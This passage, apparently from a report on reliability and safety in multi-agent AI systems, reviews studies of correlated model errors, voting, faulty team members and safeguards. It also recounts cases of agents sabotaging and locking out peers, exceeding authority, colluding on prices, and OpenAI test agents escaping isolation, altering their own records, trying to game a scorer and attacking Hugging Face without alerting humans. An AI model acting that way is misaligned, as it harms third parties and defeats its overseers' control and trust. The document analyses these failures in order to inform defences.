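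Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A principal who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected. Shared errors also affect AI monitors. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own, the marks overstated the accuracy of weaker models because the judge accepted mistakes that it also made.

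The problem also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for equivalent voters, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1.

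Using several models is still better than asking one model repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unknown quantities. On the first of its four sets of questions, the correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the same formula, any number of answers from one model count as at most 1.1 independent answers, and the limit rises to 1.7 if each answer comes from a different model.

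A vote can do worse than its best member. On questions about Colombian law, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the principal would have needed to know which model to believe. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

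Sometimes none of the models is right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no method that selects one of the models' answers could score above 94.8 per cent. With so few problems, the true rate of joint failure could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Predicting this rate from the correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.3 per cent, so testing models in pairs can make a large group look safer than it is.

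Some of these shared errors may be errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of them, either the official answer was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer. If all the agents agree on an answer other than the expected one, the principal should therefore check the expected answer too.

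A principal can measure shared errors beforehand by giving candidate models questions with known answers, and can then choose good models that fail on different questions. The principal must also decide how many votes to require. If wrongly approving something is much worse than wrongly refusing it, a bare majority may not be enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that the best threshold depends on how the errors are correlated as well as on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

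### Computers lent by strangers

Volunteer computing projects had to get reliable results from members they knew almost nothing about. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, divided the work into small jobs and sent them to volunteers' home computers. It had about a million computers at one time. Some volunteers claimed credit for jobs they had not done, to rise in a public ranking. Other volunteers' computers made mistakes. BOINC, a system that many such projects share, had more than 400,000 computers working on about 40 projects in 2007, according to Silaghi and colleagues.

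The simplest protection is to send each job to several computers and accept an answer once enough of them have returned it. The next table shows how well this works when a fixed share of results is false and all the false results match, which is the worst case.

| Matching answers required | Average runs per job, if 5% of results are false | Wrong answers accepted, if 5% are false | Wrong answers accepted, if 20% are false |
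|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.02% | 3% |

Sarmenta, a researcher at MIT, wrote in *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* that each additional vote greatly reduces errors when saboteurs are rare, but that voting at least doubles the work and performs poorly when saboteurs are common.

His alternative was spot-checking, in which the project gives computers some jobs whose answers it already knows. If a computer gets one wrong, the project can exclude it and discard its earlier results. Suppose saboteurs control 5 per cent of the computers, and each computer has faced 10 spot checks. Any computer that falsified every result has already been excluded. The most damaging strategy is to falsify one result in 11, which gives a saboteur a 39 per cent chance of surviving all 10 checks. With that strategy,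 only about 0.18 per cent of the results that the project keeps are false. Twenty checks would halve that to 0.09 per cent.

If each computer does 100 real jobs in that time, 10 checks add only 10 per cent to the work. A vote that requires two matching answers more than doubles the work and lets through more errors. But spot checks work by removing bad computers, so they do little about occasional mistakes by good ones. The project also has to hold back a computer's results until that computer has passed enough checks.

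Sarmenta's credibility scores combine voting with spot checks. The project estimates from each computer's record how likely its results are to be right, and accepts an answer once the combined probability is high enough. Suppose the project wants to be 99.9 per cent sure, and two computers with scores of 97 per cent agree. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is at least

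0.97² / (0.97² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.999,

so the project can accept the answer. Two newcomers with scores of 95 per cent reach only 99.7 per cent, so the project needs a third. A computer with a score of 99.95 per cent doesn't need a partner.

BOINC's adaptive replication also checks trusted computers less, but it doesn't need jobs with known answers. The project counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched those of other computers. As the count rises, the project sends that computer's jobs to a second machine less often. Suppose it duplicates the first 10 jobs and then a random tenth of the rest. Over 1,000 jobs it duplicates about 109, which adds about 11 per cent to the work. Duplicating every job would add 100 per cent.

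### Earning trust and then cheating

A volunteer can exploit this by doing honest work until the project stops checking most of it. If the project duplicates a tenth of a trusted computer's jobs, each false result has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, and the project accepts nine false results on average before it catches one. That average is the same whether the volunteer cheats on every job or on one in a hundred, though rarer cheating takes longer to catch.

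Nine false results may do little harm among thousands of similar jobs, especially if the project can repeat them later. But a volunteer who cares about one job could do a thousand others honestly and still have a 90 per cent chance of successfully falsifying that one. A project should therefore duplicate its most important jobs, no matter who does them. Similarly, an AI agent that has summarised a thousand documents well has not shown that it can be trusted to handle a payment.

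Spot checks are even easier to defeat if volunteers can recognise them, as some AI models can recognise tests. A saboteur can then answer the checks correctly, earn an excellent score, and falsify everything else. Duplicating real jobs avoids this weakness, because a volunteer can't tell from the job itself whether another computer has it too.

But saboteurs who work together may find out they have the same job and return the same false answer. Silaghi and colleagues devised a way to identify such groups from their results, and found it quite effective in simulations where most computers were honest.

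### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used replication on a much longer task. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right makes an error every thousand moves on average, so it has practically no chance of completing the puzzle alone.

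MAKER gave each move to a separate group of agents. Each agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. All the agents were copies of one small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The system kept collecting answers until one answer was ahead of every other by three votes, then passed that answer to the agents for the next move.

If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right one is first to lead by k votes is

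1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99.9 per cent, a lead of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. With p at 99 per cent, a lead of three gives 34 per cent and a lead of four gives 99 per cent. A tenfold increase in the error rate therefore requires only about one more vote per move.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they were not entirely independent. A few positions were unusually hard for the model for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to give long or badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. MAKER discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format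 instead of trying to repair it. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Small steps were essential. An agent that had to make 1,000 moves, with a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, would get the whole sequence right only once in about 23,000 tries, so voting on sequences that long would take far too many attempts. When each agent made only one move, most votes were right, and the system needed little more than three votes per move.

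The puzzle suited the method in other ways too. Each move had exactly one correct answer under the given strategy, so a program could count matching votes without judging them. A short description of the position gave an agent all the information it needed. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether language models could follow instructions for a very long time.

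Most work that people give to AI agents is different. Five agents asked for the best way to begin a report may give five different good answers. A language model could judge which answers mean the same thing, but it might make the same mistakes as the agents. In research, nobody knows all the steps in advance, because what an agent finds on one page determines what it should look for next. The method also assumes that at every step the agents are more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, and a single step where they favour a wrong answer can ruin everything after it.

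Meyerson and colleagues want to extend the method by having agents vote on how to divide a task as well as on how to do each part. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where a program can still check the answer.

The researchers also suggest that very small steps would make agents safer, because each agent would see little, affect little and have less opportunity to conspire with others. Those are sensible reasons to divide up work, but MAKER's success doesn't test them, because its agents had no reason to sabotage the puzzle. An agent that sees one move at a time also can't notice that the overall plan is wrong. If the researchers had supplied a bad strategy, the agents could have voted correctly on every move and still failed to solve the puzzle.

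## Faulty and misled members in AI teams

Few AI teams can put every step to a vote, as MAKER did. In most teams, an agent passes its mistakes to another agent, which may notice them or build on them.

### How ordinary teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, wanted to know why teams of language models often did little better than a single one. They collected traces, or records of whole runs, from seven systems for building such teams. They worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure by studying about 150 traces closely, and a language model then used the list to label a larger collection. The failures fall into three classes:

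- Specification: an agent departs from its task or its assigned role.
- Misalignment between agents: an agent withholds information or ignores what another one told it.
- Verification: the team stops too early, checks too little or reaches the wrong verdict when it does check.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports shares of 42, 37 and 21 per cent from an early count of about 200 traces. In the published version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which covers more than 1,600 traces, the share for verification rose from 21 to 23.5 per cent.

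These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how often teams fail. They probably also understate how much checking matters, because any mistake that reaches the user, whatever its class, has got past every check.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its teams ran on models from 2025 or earlier. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same labels to three small open models and found failures of verification or termination in 58.8 per cent of conversations. The paper's training method lowered this only to 53.5 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the 23.5 per cent, because a conversation can have several labels.

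Stronger models also fail to check one another's claims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with models that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The agents worked for different principals, such as a buyer and a seller, and held separate files. The researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Agents checked claims only where software forced them to, for instance by comparing two results automatically. The researchers labelled most of the runs by machine and may have missed some failures. They make no claim about how often each kind of failure occurs.

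A faulty check can mislead a team even when nobody intends it to. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a team that searched for proofs of open mathematical problems. Its critics had to agree unanimously, and the system treated an error in the checking process as a rejection. False criticism then entered the team's shared memory, where later attempts could rely on it.

### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

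Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one member of a team unreliable without the other members knowing. They either changed its role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The teams had two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, that wrote code, answered trick arithmetic questions, translated text and judged chatbots' answers.

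Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents unchanged but disrupted the messages between them, so that some arrived late, incomplete or not at all. They did more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The last two columns of the table give the results of the two studies in that order.

| Structure | How messages travel | Loss of performance with one faulty member | Success rate with damaged messages |
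|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat | Agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy | One agent directs or judges the others | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The hierarchy did best in one study and worst in the other. Huang and colleagues think it did well because the agent at the top saw several answers to the same problem and could reject a bad one. That advantage comes at least as much from having several answers as from having a supervisor. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the flat team gained nearly all its advantage when the damage occurred as one agent passed its evidence to the agent making the decision. If that message failed, a flat team could often get the evidence by another route. When the damage came earlier, the structures differed by less than one percentage point.

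Both results suggest that a team copes better when the agent making the decision has more than one way to get the information. Changing to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

The ranking in the older study is less certain than it looks. Huang and colleagues tested only two systems of each kind, and the systems also differed in their roles and instructions. One of the chains and one of the flat teams did only programming, the task that faults harmed most, whereas both hierarchies did all four tasks. In their conclusion, they also report that the hierarchy lost 12.1 and 9.2 per cent under the two ways of introducing faults, which doesn't match the 5.5 per cent in the abstract.

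The damage also depended on the kind of work. Across all the teams, one faulty member lowered performance by 22.6 per cent in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging answers and 4.7 in translation. A single wrong line can break a program, whereas a translation with one poor word scores almost the same.

*ResMAS* (2026) found that teams withstand random failures better as they gain members and links. But links also carry harmful instructions, as contacts did in SOE's networks. According to the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a team's structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads.

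### Mistakes above and below a supervisor

Suppose an orchestrator divides a job into ten parts. Each subagent gets its part wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the orchestrator catches four-fifths of those mistakes. This leaves an average of 0.1 wrong parts per job. Now suppose that the orchestrator itself misstates the job 5 per cent of the time and no subagent can tell. Each misstatement makes all ten parts wrong, which adds an average of 0.5 wrong parts per job. The orchestrator's mistakes therefore leave five times as many wrong parts as those of all ten subagents combined, even though it errs no more often than any one of them.

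Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. In one two-agent programming team, the score was 29.3 out of 100 when the agent doing the work was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving the instructions was faulty. In a larger team, the scores were 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The worker in the two-agent team had trouble recognising bad instructions because its role was to follow them.

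Passing on the user's original wording avoids copying errors and also helps subagents notice such mistakes. Some companies already do something similar. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes customer-service systems in which one agent hands a query to another along with everything the customer wrote.

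### Letting members object

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies: telling every agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and adding an inspector that read all messages and corrected them. The table shows the programming scores of a three-agent chain, which scored 76.2 with no faulty member.

| Kind of fault | No remedy | Members may challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
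| Changed role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the remedies recovered 96 per cent of the loss in one case and 93 per cent in the other. The agents apparently had the knowledge to spot the mistakes but did not use it until their instructions prompted them to.

These faults were unusually easy for the other agents to catch, because the researchers had added them to only one agent. Copies of one model would be worse at catching the mistakes they all make. An inspector that can rewrite every message could also do as much damage as a faulty orchestrator.

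### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of the company's own models in groups where nobody had made an agent faulty. In one experiment, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three copies of a model to port the same Python program, each to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each agent had its own machine, and all three could control a fourth machine that held the program. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

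With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own activity. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking out the others or were still unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had locked the others out before restoring their access.

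In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up the work their users had assigned.

The principals' orders created the conflict, since no agent could carry out its order without defeating the other two. The sabotage was the agents' fault, because an order to translate a program doesn't include permission to disable a colleague's account. The contest was peaceful, but it also exceeded the agents' authority, because the choice of language belonged to the principals. The truces don't show that Mythos 5 respects limits in general, as it had the highest rate of unauthorised attacks in AISI's eight-model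 test.

Shekkizhar and colleagues avoid confusing the two problems by judging each agent against its own principal's instructions. Withholding information is loyal in a negotiator but a failure in an agent that is supposed to report a security breach. In one of their cases, agents for a supplier and a client agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed information its principal had told it to keep secret.

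### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had identical instructions, separate machines and a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. The group found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8.

Independent Mythos Preview agents, each assigned one part of the code, found 21 flaws. But they used 6.5 million tokens while the group used 27 million, and about half of the group's findings were outside the code the independent agents were assigned. Within that code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the methods complement each other, although those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found.

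In this task, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil another agent's work. Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together, a task in which they depended on each other much more. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 sets of changes when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but combined few of them into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents combined most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still combined most of their changes. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

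### Collusion and overuse

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at once, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. That did little harm, but similar habits caused more trouble in another test, where agents had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. To get their own tasks done, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, and together they made the queue nearly useless. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs.

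In the pricing test, three to eight agents sold the same goods, bought at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards cost, because customers can buy from whoever charges least. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

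The sellers' principals profited from this at the customers' expense, at least if nobody enforced competition law, so the agents may have served their principals as instructed. A principal who asks several agents to bid against each other for work would be in the customers' position.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no collusion among buyers unless the instructions suggested it. When they did, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. Collusion evidently depends on the model and the market, so a principal who relies on competition between agents should test the participating models for collusion.

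### Dishonest peers and ignored colleagues

To test how models deal with liars, Anthropic gave an agent 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of two routes was faster. The agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody told it that a scout might be dishonest. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

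Another experiment, which required the opposite skill, had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that every member knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models were right in only 17 to 36 per cent, much worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

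Making agents more suspicious would probably help them resist a lying member but hurt them when the group has to believe one member with unusual information. A principal can avoid part of this problem by having members submit their evidence separately before they discuss it.

Anthropic designed these experiments to show what can go wrong, and nearly all of them used only its own models. They give little evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

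### Permissions and messages

Reid and colleagues divide safeguards into prevention controls, which make a failure less likely, and recovery controls, which detect a failure and limit the damage. Both need foundations such as reliable logs and a separate identity for each agent, and the operator has to test that the safeguards work. Their framework also distinguishes three settings. A company that runs every agent can impose any limit. Companies that share a platform depend on its agreed rules. An agent on the open internet may meet agents that nobody governs. Reid and colleagues collected possible safeguards but did not test or prescribe any.

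Designers of AI teams borrow several safeguards from human organisations, including least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. A subagent should generally receive only some of its parent's permissions, and an agent that proposes a payment should not be able to approve it. If each agent has its own credentials, the principal can see which agent did what and withdraw one agent's access without stopping the rest.

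The three Anthropic agents that came into conflict had separate accounts, but each had full control of the shared machine and could disable the others. If only one agent had been allowed to replace the program, the other two would have had to report the conflict or stop. Anthropic did not report a run with narrower permissions, so it is unclear how much they would have helped.

Agents can also use other agents to get around limits on their permissions. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, agents without web access sometimes got around the restriction, for instance by getting another part of the system to act for them. The principal therefore has to limit what an agent may do on someone else's behalf. Warnings also need to be enforced. In one run, a security agent marked a software package "BLOCK", and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. Software that withheld the release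 until the security agent approved would have stopped it.

Restricted message formats replace free text with fixed fields, such as a finding, its source and the permission behind it. They leave less room for stray instructions and private files, which the agents in these tests often pasted whole into messages. They also make missing content easier to spot. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 76 per cent of the failures that followed from partly missing content gave no immediate warning. *Maat* (2026) describes a design in which ordinary software checks every handoff for required fields and consistent names. However, its authors describe their list of the failures the design covers as conceptual, and they have published little evidence on its checks of agents' roles.

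Zhou and colleagues tested protections against damaged messages in 1,098 runs. Some protections kept the work going and others recovered lost evidence, and the two kinds rescued different runs. Recovery worked only while an undamaged copy of the evidence was still available. The faults were accidental, so the results don't show how well the protections would work against an agent that was trying to deceive.

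### Undoing, limiting and stopping

A principal can undo mistakes that earlier safeguards missed if the actions are reversible, as with code under version control. Shared memory is harder to repair, because other agents may have acted on a false entry before anyone finds it. Recording which agents wrote and read each entry would at least help trace the error's source and the agents it may have misled.

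Limits on request rates and spending can work even when no one knows what has gone wrong. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. In Anthropic's queue, limiting each agent to one request a minute instead of 30 a second would have cut 2.4 million requests to about 1,300, if they all came at 30 a second per agent. The principal would also need a limit for the whole group, or adding agents would flood the queue again. Anthropic did not test either limit. It suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but that works only if they are willing to cooperate.

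Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation, since Mythos 5 sometimes carried on in AISI's simulation after an explicit instruction to stop. An operator can instead withdraw the agent's credentials, cut its network connection or switch off its machine. These controls have to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the accounts on Anthropic's shared machine. They also have to cover any programs the agent has left running elsewhere.

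Neither Anthropic nor Huang and colleagues tested such a stop on agents that were working against it. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through a group faster than people can intervene, so some stops need to be automatic, for example when an agent exceeds its budget or contacts a machine outside its task. An operator can rehearse a stop by cutting off a healthy agent mid-job and checking that everything it started has ended. Isolation also needs testing, since OpenAI's agents bypassed theirs in July 2026.

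## The OpenAI test agents that were meant to work alone, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test that each had to take alone. About 1,200 found one another and began to work together, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got past the isolation around their tests, and some altered records of their own actions. Nobody had designed the group or put anyone in charge, but within a few days it had coordinators, rules for shared property and a way to block proposals.

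Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one about its own agents and staff. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and its two investigators worked with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Notes in a shared service

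Each agent worked in an isolated environment, but they all fetched software from one internal service. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on the service asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own.

The service failed in early July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages again. That night, an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas, starting what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

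About 95 per cent of the group ran on one research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own, perhaps because the reader and writer were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The prototype may also have had practice with such messages, since the earlier notes were on the service while OpenAI was training it.

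### A check that did not exist

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way.

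As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such scorer, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool one. Some tried to swap the program under attack for an easier one, while others tried to tamper with transcripts or the scoring. By 13 July they had found no general method. Hundreds of copies of one model had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same paper, and sharing their findings did not correct it.

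This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find records of other test runs there that would show how the scorer worked. They seem to have been less interested in solutions, because many had already decided that their own tasks were impossible.

### Owners, vetoes and recruiters

The agents used a few standard words to manage things they shared. A file or a job could have a named owner, and other agents were supposed to leave it alone. Agents used HOLD to tell others to wait, STOP to tell them to break off, and VETO to block a proposal.

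In one team, only the owner of a shared file was allowed to change it. The file disappeared, and the owner did not answer messages. Another agent tested its own copy, looked up how long the group had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead. Agents also complained that others had ignored a HOLD or overwritten their work.

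Some practices took more than one attempt to catch on. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. Hours later, another agent that was struggling with the length of the main message list apparently came up with the same idea independently, and others copied it. Agents began signing important messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one admitted it had impersonated another by mistake. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

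The most influential coordinator arrived about ten hours after the main board began. It had the same task as the agent that started the board and a much larger budget, so that agent gave the coordinator its notes. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it gave about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, but its share fell from roughly 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July.

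The coordinator also influenced agents indirectly, because the agents it chose often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent. Even so, nine out of ten assignments came from elsewhere, and other agents took over as leaders when the attack on Hugging Face began.

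Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One such agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and it apparently gave in. In an earlier test, a volunteer tried to force its environment to restart and never came back. Other agents then posted warnings not to repeat the experiment.

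METR noticed no free-riding among the agents, although Holmström's analysis of teams would predict it, since each agent did the work of its own experiments while everyone shared the results. Agents often published discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and many wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their peers.

### Who joined the attack

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack over the following hours. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on the board were not a random sample of OpenAI's agents.

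METR had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
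| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, three-quarters of the agents joined without orders, so removing the leaders might not have ended the attack.

Later events give some support to that view. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and METR could not establish why. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were gone. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on. According to OpenAI's timeline, they were downloading Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out later that day. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and taken four private code repositories.

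### Who refused

METR describes one agent that judged another agent's uploads to Hugging Face to be malicious and refused to take part at all. A second agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had suggested the email accepted the veto.

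Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent alerted a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few raised concerns on the message board instead, which meant reporting the group to its own members. A principal could give agents an easy way to contact a person, but so few of these agents considered doing so that a reporting channel alone would probably not have exposed the group.

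### Impossible tasks and rewards for cheating

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), no model had ever produced a correct answer in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. METR reports that the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, so some of the 700 may be impossible too.

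Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, in some cases far longer than its commercial products allow. This may be partly because an agent with more time has more chances to come across the board.

OpenAI believes training its models in teamwork prepared them for some of this behaviour. In rare cases during training, agents improvised channels when the official messaging tool was off, and training reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the research prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

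Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes a later experiment at Anthropic that suggests how such habits spread. Researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, and the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations.

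Financiarul also describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose success earns 1 point and either kind of failure earns 0. Even a 1 per cent chance of cheating successfully is then worth 0.01 points, while an honest admission is worth nothing. If a detected attempt cost c points, cheating would pay only if its chance of success were above

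c / (1 + c),

which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 point. A developer would have to apply the penalty during training. The developer would also have to detect most of the cheating, or the penalty could teach the model to hide it better.

### Which warnings reached whom

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
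|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the network | On-call staff | Traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, followed by another alert | Incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
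| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Incident responders | Stopped the test runs |

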